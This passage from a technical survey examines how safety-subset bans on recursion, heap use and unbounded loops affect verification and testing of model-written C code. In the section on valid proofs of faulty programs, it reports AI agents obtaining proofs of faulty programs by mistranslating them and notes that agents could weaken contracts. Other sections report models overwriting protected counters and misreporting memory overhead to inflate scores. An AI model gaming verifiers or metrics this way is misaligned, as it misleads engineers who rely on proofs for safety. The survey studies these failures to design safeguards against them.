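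Better evidence on the bans would need different tasks. A checksum algorithm goes through a buffer once, so a model has no reason to use recursion or the heap. Parsing nested expressions would give it a reason to use recursion, and storing a list of unknown length would give it a reason to use the heap. In *The Reliability Gap*, Jarrin and Antonie ran C programs written by language models under dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, and often found leaked heap memory and programs that hung. Unrestricted models evidently do use the heap and write loops that fail to end, and a count dominated by type names would hardly reveal this.

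The newest models in these compliance counts date from December 2025. Current models may follow the rules much better, especially when they work as agents that can run a checker.

### Repairing violations and training models to avoid them

Umer also asked the chatbots to repair their own code. For three frequently broken rules, they fixed 42 of 79 violations. ChatGPT fixed all nine of its violations, while DeepSeek fixed none of its five sign conversions.

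Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai's *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* describes MISRA Copilot, which Toyota's software company Woven by Toyota built with Microsoft. One agent proposes a fix, a second reviews its readability, and a third checks it against the rules and reports a confidence level. The agents can look up how engineers fixed similar violations. In a trial on driver-assistance code, the tool resolved 81.5% of violations, compared with about 50% for a single general-purpose model, and 97.1% of its code was syntactically correct. Engineers approve every change. The company gives no figures on whether the repaired code still behaved as before, which matters because each repair may introduce a new fault, as Boogerd and Moonen warned.

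Lunghi and colleagues measured this risk directly, though for security rules in Python. Their tool runs a static analyser after each line the model writes. If the analyser raises an alert, the tool deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and lets the model continue. On a set of tasks chosen to trigger alerts, this method raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both secure and working from 52.5% to 64.4%. The method used 1.7 times as many output tokens as writing the code without feedback, whereas the best method that repairs finished programs reached 66.2% with 9.8 times as many.

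The method worked best for rules with a local fix, such as replacing one library with another. Two older Qwen models often broke the program when the fix required restructuring it. Many of MISRA's type and style rules have local fixes, but removing recursion or the heap usually means restructuring, as the rewritten tree sum in the section on theory showed. Feedback may therefore work less well for the bans on recursion and the heap than the totals for all rules suggest.

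Lunghi and colleagues also found that a checker's results are an unreliable measure of code written with that checker's feedback. On the same tasks, analyser feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security assessment confirmed a significant improvement in only two. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave small, older models feedback from a compiler, the analyser CodeQL and the symbolic execution engine KLEE. For CodeLlama 7B, errors reported by CodeQL fell by 83.7% over 5,000 C tasks, but this result is open to the same doubt because CodeQL had also supplied feedback for the repairs.

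A more demanding test of fine-tuning comes from *CertiCoder*, in which Gou, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on MISRA C:2012 by contrasting compliant and non-compliant code rule by rule. They then measured how often a program both complied and solved its task, which came from the programming contest site Codeforces. Before training, the models almost never managed both. Afterwards, their joint score reached what Gou and colleagues call "measurable" levels, generally without a loss of correctness. These are small models of an older generation, so their low starting point is weak evidence about larger ones.

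### Whether compliance costs correctness

Öztop sees a trade-off between compliance and correctness, mainly because Claude had the fewest violations on COBS and the most broken files. The evidence is weak. Only two of Claude's files failed, and on CRC16 Claude had the most violations of all six assistants while every file worked. Microsoft Copilot had the most violations on COBS but was no more reliable than DeepSeek or GitHub Copilot.

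Both of Claude's failures also came from extra zeros in the encoded message. The prompt named zero as the delimiter but also required an output without zeros. If the extra zeros were at the end, Claude may have added the delimiter, in which case the ambiguous prompt caused the failures.

The 83% study is better suited to the question, since it compares the same models with and without the extra instructions. The share of programs that passed their tests changed little overall, but it fell significantly for GPT-4.1 with three rules and for o3 with ten. Following common MISRA C++ rules therefore seems to do little harm to correctness on average, but a team should rerun its tests whenever it changes the instructions.

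Following a rule can do much more harm when the rule conflicts with the task. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, the specification required a server to accept connections from other machines, and the analyser flagged the line that allowed this. The models removed the line in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable, even though their instructions gave the task priority over the alert. In safety-critical C, a similar conflict could arise when a model has to give a loop a fixed limit, because the checker accepts any constant, including one that is too small for the real data.

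A repair can also satisfy a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. When Umer pointed out that Meta AI's program calculated a checksum but never used it, the chatbot made `main` return the checksum as the program's exit code. By convention, a nonzero exit code signals failure, so a successful run now looks like a failed one unless the checksum is zero.

### Generating and verifying as separate tools

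*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built by Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. Its three tools generate code, edit it and verify it against a set of rules. Most coding agents decide when to run a check. With this assistant, a developer can also run the verification tool directly on any code, because the model that wrote a function is a poor judge of whether that function needs checking.

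The researchers tested several models on 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 of them in C. Each prompt contained the function's requirements and the rules. The best model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per C function, compared with 2.45 in code by AUMOVIO's engineers. Two versions of the same model fine-tuned on AUMOVIO's code, with the rules still in the prompt, did slightly worse on C, averaging 1.31 and 1.67 violations. For C++, human-written code had the fewest coding violations.

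The checkers used by Zinovyeva and colleagues search for text patterns, such as a null check before each use of a pointer. The models add these checks everywhere, while engineers leave them out when the calling function already guarantees a valid pointer. Zinovyeva and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the models write better C than the engineers. The redundant checks take up memory and complicate timing analysis. Safety rules that require them can also make full test coverage harder to reach, because a test of the whole program can never take a branch for a null pointer that no caller passes.

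Nine AUMOVIO developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. They named the verification tool as their most-used slightly more often than the other two, and some ran it on code that people had written. One developer said the generated code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The study did not compile or test the generated functions, but some of the experiments on automotive modules in the next section did.

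The verification tool cannot enforce all three bans either, because a pattern search cannot trace calls through several functions to detect that the last one calls the first. Zinovyeva and colleagues excluded every rule that requires such analysis, and they say production use still needs an established checker.

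## Experiments on verifying and testing model-written code

Several research groups have run verifiers as well as rule checkers on model-written code. The experiments most relevant to the three bans use control software from the truck maker Scania.

### Control modules for trucks

A Scania truck contains tens of small computers that run control modules written in C. A scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and the module reads its inputs from a shared database, does its calculations and writes the results back. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) chose three such modules: one that warns of low steering fluid, one that switches on the brake lights and one that activates a backup for the power steering. Scania's own versions have 150 to 400 lines, follow guidelines almost identical to MISRA C, and contain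 no loops or recursion.

The researchers wrote a contract for each module by hand in ACSL, a specification language for C. A language model wrote the code, and the deductive verifier Frama-C tried to prove that it met the contract. One of the 17 conditions for the brake-light module comes down to this:

```
(state == NORMAL || state == EMERGENCY_LIMITED) && voltage != LOW
    ==> brake_light == TRUE
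```

This condition alone allows a program that never switches the brake lights off, and such a faulty module would pass if the other 16 conditions left the same gap. Patil and colleagues therefore also compared the generated code with Scania's, using a tool that tries to show that two programs behave identically. They found that models could write provably correct code without feedback from the verifier.

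In a larger follow-up, success varied widely by module. Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, tested ten models on three industrial modules. They used four styles of prompt, which included a worked example, a request to reason step by step, both or neither. The code passed verification in 540 of 800 attempts (68%) for one module, 59 of 800 (7%) for another and 46 of 800 (6%) for the third.

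Scania's modules typically have no unbounded loops or recursion. If these three modules follow the same style, the bans cannot explain a tenfold difference between them. Models most often breached the non-functional requirements by reading or writing a shared value more than once, or by giving a variable a wider scope than it needed, and the bans cover neither.

In a newer experiment, the same group looked more closely at one easy module and one hard one (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026, *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*). These were the steering-fluid module and a module that blocks a gearbox when the engine might overspeed. Frama-C ran for up to ten minutes on each model-written program.

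| Module | Who wrote the code | Result of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scania's engineers | proved in 15 seconds |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs | proved in 8 and 9 seconds |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | proved in 18 seconds |
| Steering fluid | Scania's engineers | proved in 8 seconds |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs | no proof in 10 minutes |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | no proof in 10 minutes |

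The three unproved programs may still be correct, since a timeout means only that the provers did not finish. To explain the timeouts, Amilon and colleagues point to the complexity of the module and the completeness of its specification. The steering-fluid module has to remember a timer from one execution cycle to the next so that the warning appears only after several consistent readings. Its written requirements were also poor, and the researchers resolved the ambiguities by reading Scania's code, which the models could not do. Length does not explain the timeouts, because GPT-4o's version has 83 lines compared with 88 in the engineers' version, although Sonnet's versions are about twice as long as the engineers'.

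Helper functions may have contributed too. Frama-C normally checks one function at a time, so each helper needs its own contract. The engineers' version has no helpers, and the toolchain relies on the model to supply contracts for any helpers the model adds.

Writing and checking the specifications took about two weeks of an engineer's time per module, and code that obeys the bans still needs all of them. For the 88 lines of steering-fluid code, the contracts for the module's own functions were 127 lines long, and those for the functions it calls added another 109.

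A proof against a contract can also miss side effects that the contract does not mention. Amilon and colleagues give the example of a small monitoring module that should switch off its own warning by calling `tmon_warn_write(0)`. A faulty version calls `xmon_warn_write(0)`, which changes a value belonging to another module. The researchers wrote 17 rules about how modules may interact, based partly on mistakes that models had made in the 2025 experiments, and built a checker for most of them. These rules are undecidable for C in general because of features such as recursion and function pointers. The researchers expect them to be decidable for code like Scania's, so the ban on recursion does help here. All six model-written programs in the table's experiment passed the new checks, including two whose prompts left out the description of the permitted calls. The header files probably gave the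 model enough information.

### Recursion instead of loops

Mukherjee and Delaware (2024), in *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs*, restricted model-written C in nearly the opposite way. Their system, SynVer, tells GPT-4o to write no loops and to invent no helper functions. Any repetition must use recursion, as in this function, which appends one linked list to another:

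```c
struct node *append(struct node *a, struct node *b)
{
    if (a == NULL) { return b; }
    a->next = append(a->next, b);
    return a;
}
```

The contract states that if `a` and `b` start two separate lists, the result starts a list with the contents of the first followed by those of the second. As with the recursive sum over a tree, the verifier can assume the contract holds for the inner call and check only the last step, which attaches that call's result to the first record.

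A version with a loop would walk to the last record of `a` and attach `b` there. Its proof needs an invariant stating that the records already passed, the current record and those still ahead together make up the original list. Mukherjee and Delaware proved programs of this kind by hand and found that such invariants were a major obstacle to automation. Similarly, they excluded new helper functions because someone would have to supply a contract for each.

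They gave the resulting programs to four verifiers, along with the contracts but no further hints. SepAuto is their own tool.

| Tasks | Frama-C | VeriFast | RefinedC | SepAuto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and arrays (19) | 17 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Pointers, lists and trees (23) | 4 | 9 | 20 | 21 |

Frama-C's results seem to support a ban on dynamic memory. The tool handled arrays well, but in the second group it proved only programs with simple pointers. RefinedC shows the reverse pattern because its designers built it around ownership of memory, much like SPARK's rule for pointers. A team that uses RefinedC would gain little from replacing lists with arrays. SepAuto does well on both groups partly because Mukherjee and Delaware had already added support for lists and search trees. Supporting each new data structure requires more proof work by an expert.

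A brake controller could not use most of these programs. A recursive function that visits an array of 10,000 elements may need 10,000 stack frames, and proving its result correct does not usually show that the stack is large enough. The ban on loops without a fixed limit offers another way to avoid invariants, since a verifier can unroll a loop if its limit is small. Amilon and colleagues consider this possible for small modules, but larger programs need contracts and invariants.

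None of these studies gave the same model the same tasks with and without the three bans and then compared the proofs. Mukherjee and Delaware came closest, by repeating their tasks with a prompt that didn't mention their own restriction. For the 23 pointer, list and tree tasks, all the programs were correct with either prompt. With the full prompt, all 23 also obeyed the restriction. With the other prompt, only 12 did, and most programs that needed repetition used loops. The restriction therefore did not reduce correctness, at least on textbook exercises that GPT-4o may have seen in training. But the comparison did not measure how many of the unrestricted programs a verifier could prove.

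Even that count would need careful interpretation. Frama-C usually can't prove anything useful about a loop without an invariant, so a comparison without hints would favour recursion. A fairer experiment would also record how many invariants and contracts each version needed and whether a person or a language model supplied them. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, by Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, describes a later version of SynVer in which a second model helps to write the proofs that the symbolic engine cannot finish. That version still restricts the syntax of the code.

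### Feedback from the verifier

A model can often correct its code when given the reason a proof failed. *VeCoGen* (2024) describes a tool that prompts a model for candidate programs, then feeds compiler and verifier messages back to it until a candidate meets the formal specification. The tool solved 13 of 15 programming contest problems.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this feedback with a system, FORGE. A language model writes Java controllers, and FORGE extracts formal models from the code for three verifiers. Dafny checks individual transitions against contracts, FDR4 explores the behaviour of the whole state machine, and Isabelle proves that the machine cannot get stuck and that its invariants hold. FORGE turns each failure into a correction request for the language model.

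The researchers tested FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The controllers ranged from about 220 to 618 lines. All 15 runs, five for each system, ended with fully verified code, compared with none of 30 single attempts without feedback. In a further test, the model had extra attempts and could respond to compiler errors but received no reports from the verifiers, and every run failed verification.

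FORGE still depends on people for its specifications. Wei and colleagues had to write between 23 and 81 requirements for each system. The proofs apply to the extracted models, so a mistake in the extraction could hide a fault in the Java code.

FORGE accepts only a subset of Java, which its designers chose to make the extraction faithful. They contrast this with MISRA and similar subsets, which they describe as aiming for predictable behaviour at run time. The gas-seeking robot's code passes around lists of sensor readings, which Java keeps on the heap, so the heap ban would have excluded code that FORGE verified in every run. The restrictions that help evidently depend on the tool, as they did for Frama-C and RefinedC.

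A bounded model checker can provide feedback even without a written specification. *A New Era in Software Security* describes ESBMC-AI, which gives ESBMC's counterexamples to a language model to repair the code, then checks the result again. The paper evaluates the system on 50,000 C programs from FormAI, a collection written by GPT-3.5, and reports high accuracy in repairing buffer overflows, arithmetic overflows and invalid pointer accesses. The second check shows that ESBMC no longer finds the error, but without a specification it cannot show that the repaired program still behaves as intended.

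### Valid proofs of the wrong program

An agent that controls what the verifier receives can obtain a valid proof of a faulty program. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) showed this with unrestricted Python. Each of 103 tasks came with a correct program, a faulty one and an assertion about the result. Since the verifier, Dafny, cannot read Python, an AI agent first had to translate the program and the assertion.

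One of Lahiri's examples adds 1 to every number in a list and computes the average. A faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total:

```python
return (sum(l) + 1) / len(l)
```

If the agent translates this line as though it added 1 to every number, Dafny will prove the assertion, and the proof will be valid for the translated program. When an agent did the whole job at once, it produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones. Its verdicts were no better than chance, even though an established verifier had checked every proof.

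Lahiri's remedy was to divide the work into stages, so that whoever translated the program did not know what the proof should establish. Safeguards also stopped the agent from changing the translated program while searching for a proof. With these precautions, the Dafny version proved 70% of the correct programs and refuted 46% of the faulty ones. Its verdicts were 92% accurate, compared with 72% for a model that judged each program without a proof. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program may receive.

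The version that used the bounded model checker CBMC instead of Dafny found more bugs. It produced counterexamples for 63% of the faulty programs, and 90% of its bug reports were correct. Less capable frontier models did significantly worse at both proving and refuting correctness, so results from models only a year or two old may be a poor guide to how current ones perform.

Frama-C and CBMC read C source code directly, so C needs no translation step, whether or not it is restricted to a safety subset. An agent allowed to edit the contracts can still weaken them until a faulty program passes. In Amilon and colleagues' toolchain, people write the main contracts, and the agent writes only the code and the contracts for its own helpers.

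### Unrestricted C++ under a bounded model checker

Most programmers use far more of a language than the safety subsets allow. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs written by older-generation models (Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) with 1,695 human-written ones for the same 851 contest problems. They ran ESBMC on each program with ten copies of each loop body and a one-minute limit.

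At first, ESBMC could not read 56.5% of the programs. Two thirds of these failures were caused by a line that includes `bits/stdc++.h`, a header that contest programmers use to load the whole standard library at once. This header conflicts with ESBMC's own versions of the standard headers. After the researchers replaced the line and made two other harmless edits, ESBMC still could not read 26% of the programs.

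Another 34% ran out of time. Going by the published percentages, about a fifth of the human-written programs timed out, compared with 34% to 44% of the programs from each of the three models. ESBMC reached a verdict on 59% of the human-written programs but only 33% to 39% of each model's. These counts do not show why the models' code was harder to verify. They also compare different programs by different authors, even if the tasks are the same.

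The three bans would have addressed only some of these problems. A ban on heap allocation would exclude many C++ containers, but the conflicting header would still be allowed. A loop with a fixed limit of 100,000 iterations would satisfy the loop ban but still far exceed ten copies. A list of headers that ESBMC can read might help a team that wants to use the tool as much as a ban on recursion would.

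Mahmud and colleagues also ran the programs with sanitizers, which are checks the compiler adds to a program to report memory errors and undefined arithmetic as they happen. Of the 4,962 programs they could run this way, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Only 120 of the 1,817 programs flagged by at least one method were flagged by both, an agreement of 0.07, where 1 would mean that both flagged exactly the same programs.

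Some of this disagreement arises because a program that ESBMC could not read or finish checking counts as unflagged, even though ESBMC never cleared it. The methods also examine different executions. Suppose a program adds two numbers that the contest rules limit to 1,000. Unless someone gives ESBMC that limit, it can report an overflow for inputs near two billion, which no contest test contains. Conversely, a sanitizer can catch a write outside an array in the five-hundredth iteration of a loop, well past the ten iterations that ESBMC checks.

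The two methods gave opposite results on whose code is safer. After adjusting for program length and test results, the odds of a sanitizer error were about twice as high for model-written code as for human-written code. But among programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict, model-written code had lower odds of a reported violation. The verdicts without a violation are also weak evidence of safety, because the researchers switched off unwinding assertions, which would have shown whether ten copies of each loop were enough to cover every iteration.

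The loop ban would allow ESBMC to check a program completely when the fixed loop limits are small enough to unroll in full, but it would not provide the contest's input constraints.

Very small models can fail to write code worth verifying. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from 166 sections of real requirements documents. More than a quarter of the functions were stubs, meaning they were empty, returned a constant or contained a placeholder. Even after two rounds of repair using the compiler's error messages, more than 80% of the sections had no usable code.

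A stub violates none of the three bans, and a checker that tests only for overflows and invalid memory accesses will report no errors in it. Low violation counts are therefore meaningful only if someone also checks that the function meets its requirements.

The same experiment tested an instruction to write "secure, robust, and defensive" code. The share of reasoning steps about security rose from 7% to 18%, and the share of functions with a recognisable safety check rose from 23% to 39%. In at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, the researchers' text search found no check in the code. The search can miss unusual checks, but the result is a reason to inspect the code itself rather than rely on a model's statement that it has followed a rule. An exploratory run of ESBMC on the usable programs found no clear difference between the two prompts.

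### Missing contracts

Model-written functions often depend on conditions that only their callers check. Sun and colleagues, whose rule for including small functions appeared in the section on theory, found this pattern repeatedly in systems code written by language models. Their example adapts a function from VibeOS, an AI-generated operating system. An equivalent version looks like this:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p)
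{
    uint32_t low  = p[0] + 256u * p[1];
    uint32_t high = p[2] + 256u * p[3];
    return low + 65536u * high;
}
```

The function has no loops, recursion or dynamic memory, so it is easy to analyse. It is safe only if `p` points to at least four readable bytes, but the code does not specify this condition. A bounded model checker run on the function alone will report an invalid read.

Sun and colleagues' system, BMC-Agent, uses language models to recover such conditions and a bounded model checker to test them. In this example, an agent first proposes that `p` must not be null. The model checker finds a counterexample in which `p` is valid but fewer than four bytes follow. BMC-Agent then examines the function's callers and finds that none can produce this situation, so the agent proposes a stricter precondition, that `p` must point to at least four readable bytes. Before accepting it,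 the system checks that the callers' inputs satisfy it. The model checker can then prove `read_u32` safe under that precondition and use the contract in place of the function's body when it checks the callers.

The resulting proof covers the calls within the program. If outside code can also call `read_u32`, it may still pass a buffer that is too short. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the function's contract with outside users. An inferred contract may also include a mistake in the code as intended behaviour, so the agent looks at several callers as well as the function itself.

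In the example, the function that calls `read_u32` loops a number of times set by a network packet. The code checks that number against the packet's length, so the loop is safe if the stated length is right, but the loop has no constant bound. Holzmann's rule would require one, which would simplify the caller's proof but would not supply the missing contract for `read_u32`.

BMC-Agent has found confirmed defects in mature libraries that developers had already tested heavily with random inputs. Sun and colleagues also applied it to model-written operating systems and compilers. These programs do not follow a safety subset, so bounded model checking can find bugs in model-written code without the subset's bans. However, BMC-Agent's proofs hold only up to chosen loop bounds, and it records a check that times out as inconclusive.

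### Tests written by language models

A counterexample from a model checker can be the starting point for a test. When BMC-Agent finds a possible fault, a language model writes a small program that passes the solver's input values to the highest function in the call chain that can accept them. BMC-Agent then compiles and runs the program to check whether the fault really occurs.

The test-oracle problem arises again when a program produces wrong output without crashing. Lahiri's Python data give some idea of how well models can write oracles. GPT-4 had written several postconditions for each programming task from its description alone. Researchers scored each postcondition by the share of faulty programs it caught, much as a mutation score rates tests by the share of deliberately altered programs they expose. Lahiri selected the highest-scoring postcondition for each of 155 tasks, ensuring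 that each caught at least one faulty program.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 100 varied test inputs per task. The reference programs violated six postconditions on these inputs, although the tasks may not have allowed some of the inputs. The tests for another 33 tasks did not finish, and Lahiri discarded those too. Of the remaining 116 postconditions, 13 restricted only the type of the result. For example, a postcondition that requires only a list rejects a program that returns a number but accepts any incorrect list.

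The model-written inputs helped to find mistakes in model-written oracles because a trusted reference program was available for every task. A team writing a new brake controller has no such program, so when a test fails, an engineer has to consult the requirements to find out whether the test or the code is wrong.

Asking for varied inputs does not guarantee the coverage that safety standards require either. For code with small fixed loop limits, KLEE or CBMC can search for the missing inputs, as they did for the railway software. A language model could then propose the expected result for each input from the written requirements, without seeing the code. An engineer would still have to check each proposal, though that might take less time than working out the result from scratch.

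## Systems that confine model-written code to a small language

Vulcan, a research system from the University of Texas at Austin, restricts code more than the three bans do. Language models write its code in Anvil, a language without pointers, arrays, heap allocation, recursion or unbounded loops, and a parser rejects any code outside the language. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) use the system to generate heuristics, the rules of thumb that computer systems use to manage their resources. For example, when a cache is full, a heuristic picks which stored object to delete. The best rule depends on the workload, so a company may want a different one for each deployment, and that would be too many to review by hand.

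These heuristics do not control vehicles, but the researchers compared restricted and unrestricted generation on the same task. They measured how well the heuristics performed, not how easily a tool could verify them.

### What unrestricted models wrote

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write cache heuristics in ordinary code for the simulator libCacheSim. They compared each heuristic with FIFO, which deletes the object that entered the cache first.

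One set-up was an evolutionary search, in which the simulator scored each heuristic and the best ones became examples for the next round. After fifty rounds, several heuristics, including the best-scoring one, had a declared overhead of 16 bytes per cached object but allocated up to 40. The simulator uses the declared figure to decide whether another object fits. With 100-byte objects, it would admit about 21% too many, which inflates the score. After the researchers corrected the figures by hand, the best heuristic beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%, depending on the recorded workload.

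In the other set-up, the agent Claude Code could read and edit the simulator's source code, and it wrote ten heuristics. Four altered counters that a heuristic may read but must not change. One could free the same block of memory twice (a double free), which can corrupt the allocator's records. The tests missed this bug because the simulator can remove objects in two ways and the tests used only one. The best of the ten beat FIFO by 0.2% to 23%. The paper's appendix lists much higher gains for the agent's heuristics, 36.4% to 46.8%, with no explanation for the difference, so the bugs are firmer evidence than the gains.

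A ban on heap allocation would have prevented the double free, but a heuristic could still have overwritten a counter or reported 16 instead of 40, since either takes just one assignment.

At the opposite extreme, the researchers had an existing rule propose eight objects for deletion and let the model's function only choose among them. None of these functions had a safety bug, but nearly all the gain disappeared. When the existing rule was LRU, which deletes the object that has gone unused for longest, the best result was 0.05% to 7.76% better than FIFO, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for LRU alone.

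### How Vulcan and Anvil work

Vulcan gives the model more freedom than a choice among eight objects, but much less than a whole simulator. For each task, a developer writes a template of about 60 to 100 lines that collects the raw data, calls the function the model wrote and carries out the decision. The function returns either one number, such as how many servers to run, or a score for each candidate. Because the function cannot store anything between calls, the model selects "listeners" from a library, which are components that record a signal and return information about it, such as its average or its last ten values.

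A simplified scoring function for a cache might look like this:

```cpp
double score(store &fs, int64_t id)        // the lowest score leaves the cache
{
    double last  = fs.get_latest(last_access, id);
    double count = fs.get_latest(access_count, id);
    return last + 10 * count;
}
```

Objects that programs have used recently or often get high scores and stay in the cache. The two `get_latest` calls query listeners.

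Each of Anvil's exclusions secures one of three properties.

| Anvil excludes | Property secured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Memory safety: no access out of bounds or after release, and no double free | The code contains no address or index that could be wrong |
| Heap allocation and stored data | No leaks: memory use does not grow without limit | Nothing the function creates outlasts the call |
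| Recursion and unbounded loops | Termination | Every loop has a limit, and no chain of calls returns to its start |

Anvil therefore includes all three bans and adds several more. It has no arrays, so a program cannot rebuild the heap as a pool of records. An Anvil function also keeps no data between calls, so the difficulty with `slot` described in the section on theory cannot arise in the model's code.

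Anvil's compiler parses the model's code, rejects any forbidden construct and translates the rest into C. Anvil resembles C, so arithmetic, conditionals and bounded loops pass through unchanged. An ordinary compiler such as gcc then compiles the result together with the listeners. The translation takes less than a second, and the finished heuristic runs as fast as other C code. Nobody has to write a contract or a loop invariant, and there is no solver that could time out.

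An Anvil program can use external functions written in C or C++ by declaring each function's name, arguments and return type. All values passed between the program and these functions are single numbers. The program has the three properties only if every external function it uses has them too.

One of the published heuristics contains a loop that calls `get_kth(has_spot, i)` to read 18 past values from a listener. If the model had configured that listener to keep only ten values, the last eight calls would refer to entries that do not exist. The parser would still accept the code, because a call with an integer argument is legal. The program could then read outside an array unless `get_kth` checks its argument. The ban on arrays thus moves the bounds check into `get_kth`, which a developer can write correctly once for all generated programs. The model also sets how many values a listener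 keeps, so its code can use a lot of memory without allocating any directly.

### How the restricted heuristics performed

The heuristic with that loop decides when to rent cheap cloud computers. Providers sell spare capacity as "spot" machines for as little as an eleventh of the normal price, but can take them back at any time. For a job with a deadline, a scheduler must repeatedly choose between using a spot machine, using a normal one and waiting. Dwivedula and colleagues compared the schedulers on 21,600 simulated jobs, against a greedy baseline that uses spot machines whenever possible and switches to a normal one only when the deadline is at risk.

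| Scheduler | Average saving per job over the greedy rule |
|---|---|
| Uniform Progress, the best hand-made rule | about $1.45 |
| Vulcan without listeners | about $2.70 |
| Unrestricted search with language models | $4.31 |
| Vulcan | $7.12 |

Vulcan's scheduler saved 4.9 times as much as Uniform Progress and 1.7 times as much as the unrestricted search, which had the same budget of 100 iterations. The 4.9 looks large partly because Uniform Progress barely improves on the greedy rule and costs more than that rule on 52% of the jobs. Vulcan's scheduler uses the recent history of spot machines to judge whether they are scarce and, if so, switches to a normal machine earlier.

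Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that Vulcan did better than unrestricted search because it had fewer possibilities to explore. The comparison appears to use one search per method, so another run might narrow the gap. Without the listeners, the restricted scheduler saved less than the unrestricted one, because it had only the latest value of each signal.

On a harder version of the task, in which jobs can also move between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than unrestricted search. This shortfall comes from the interface, not from Anvil's exclusions. The scheduler decides whether to move a job before it compares destinations, so an especially attractive destination cannot prompt a move.

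Vulcan's cache heuristics had mixed results. Across 32 combinations of workload and cache settings, they beat all nine established methods in two cases and ranked in the top three in 13. A heuristic for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fastest memory outperformed the best hand-made one by 14% on one benchmark and matched it on three others.

### What the language prevents and what the interface prevents

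Vulcan combines a small language with a narrow interface, but a developer could use either alone. The model could write ordinary C++ behind the same interface, or write a whole cache in Anvil with many external functions, and these two designs would prevent different faults.

| Fault | Anvil with a wide interface | C++ with Vulcan's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Double free | Impossible | Possible if the function allocates memory |
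| Endless loop | Impossible | Possible |
| False report of memory use | Possible if the model supplies the figure | Prevented, because the developer's code keeps the accounts |
| Overwritten counter | Possible if an external function allows it | Prevented, unless the function writes through a stray pointer |

Vulcan's interface prevented the more common bugs in the cache experiment. The functions that chose among eight objects had no safety bugs even without Anvil, though they had little opportunity for any. Dwivedula and colleagues report no search that used Vulcan's interface with ordinary C++, so it is unclear how many bugs Anvil itself prevented. Anvil's advantage is that it rules out some kinds of bugs entirely, including some that tests miss, such as the double free.

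Neither the language nor the interface ensures a good decision. For example, the parser would accept the scoring function above if it returned `-last`, even though the cache would then delete whatever a program had just used.

Arithmetic errors are also possible. One published cache heuristic, in simplified form, divides an object's access count by the time between its insertion and its last access, which may be zero for a new object. Anvil passes arithmetic to C unchanged, and its three guarantees do not cover division by zero or overflow. The scores are also floating-point numbers, which are hard for solvers to reason about, so proving more about these functions may be difficult even though they are short.

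Code that is guaranteed to terminate can still take too long to run. During the search, the researchers discarded any cache heuristic that took more than 100 seconds on a million requests. The heuristics they kept still took 13.4 times as long as FIFO on average.

### eBPF and its verifier

The Linux kernel has long placed similar conditions on programs it accepts from users. eBPF lets an administrator load a program into the running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or decide which task runs next. A mistake there could crash the machine, so a verifier in the kernel analyses every program before it may run. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier is meant to exclude: invalid memory accesses, wrong types, unreleased resources, endless execution, stack overflow, and undefined behaviour such as division by zero.

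This list is longer than Anvil's, and eBPF programs may use pointers and keep data between runs. But acceptance depends on what the verifier can prove about the compiled program, whereas Anvil's parser checks only which constructs the source code contains.

At first, the verifier rejected every program with a loop, as Corbet reported in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018). This was stricter than Holzmann's rule, because it excluded even a four-iteration loop unless the compiler had unrolled it. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* explains that the verifier looked for jumps back to an earlier point on the same path. A program could also have no more than 4,096 instructions.

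Developers found ways around the size limit. Starovoitov's kernel patch (*bpf*) replaced it for administrators' programs with a limit of one million instructions that the verifier may process. The old limit still applies to programs from users without special privileges, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

Linux 5.3 added support for bounded loops. The verifier goes through them one iteration at a time, and each iteration counts towards the million-instruction limit. Starovoitov noted in the code that this method may miss some infinite loops, in which case the limit ends the analysis.

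The limit also stops programs that would have finished. Two nested loops of 1,000 iterations each obey Holzmann's rule, but they run the inner body a million times. Programmers can avoid the problem by calling `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that runs the loop for them. According to *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*, it allows about eight million iterations because the loop is part of the trusted kernel.

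*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes an experimental alternative. For a counter that runs from 0 to 999, the verifier would analyse the loop body once for the whole range and then confirm that another pass adds nothing new. This resembles Astrée's widening. The new method cut the verifier's work by more than half for 89 of 382 complex programs. But in the full test set of about 6,700 programs, 38 unchanged programs that the old verifier had accepted now failed.

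### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

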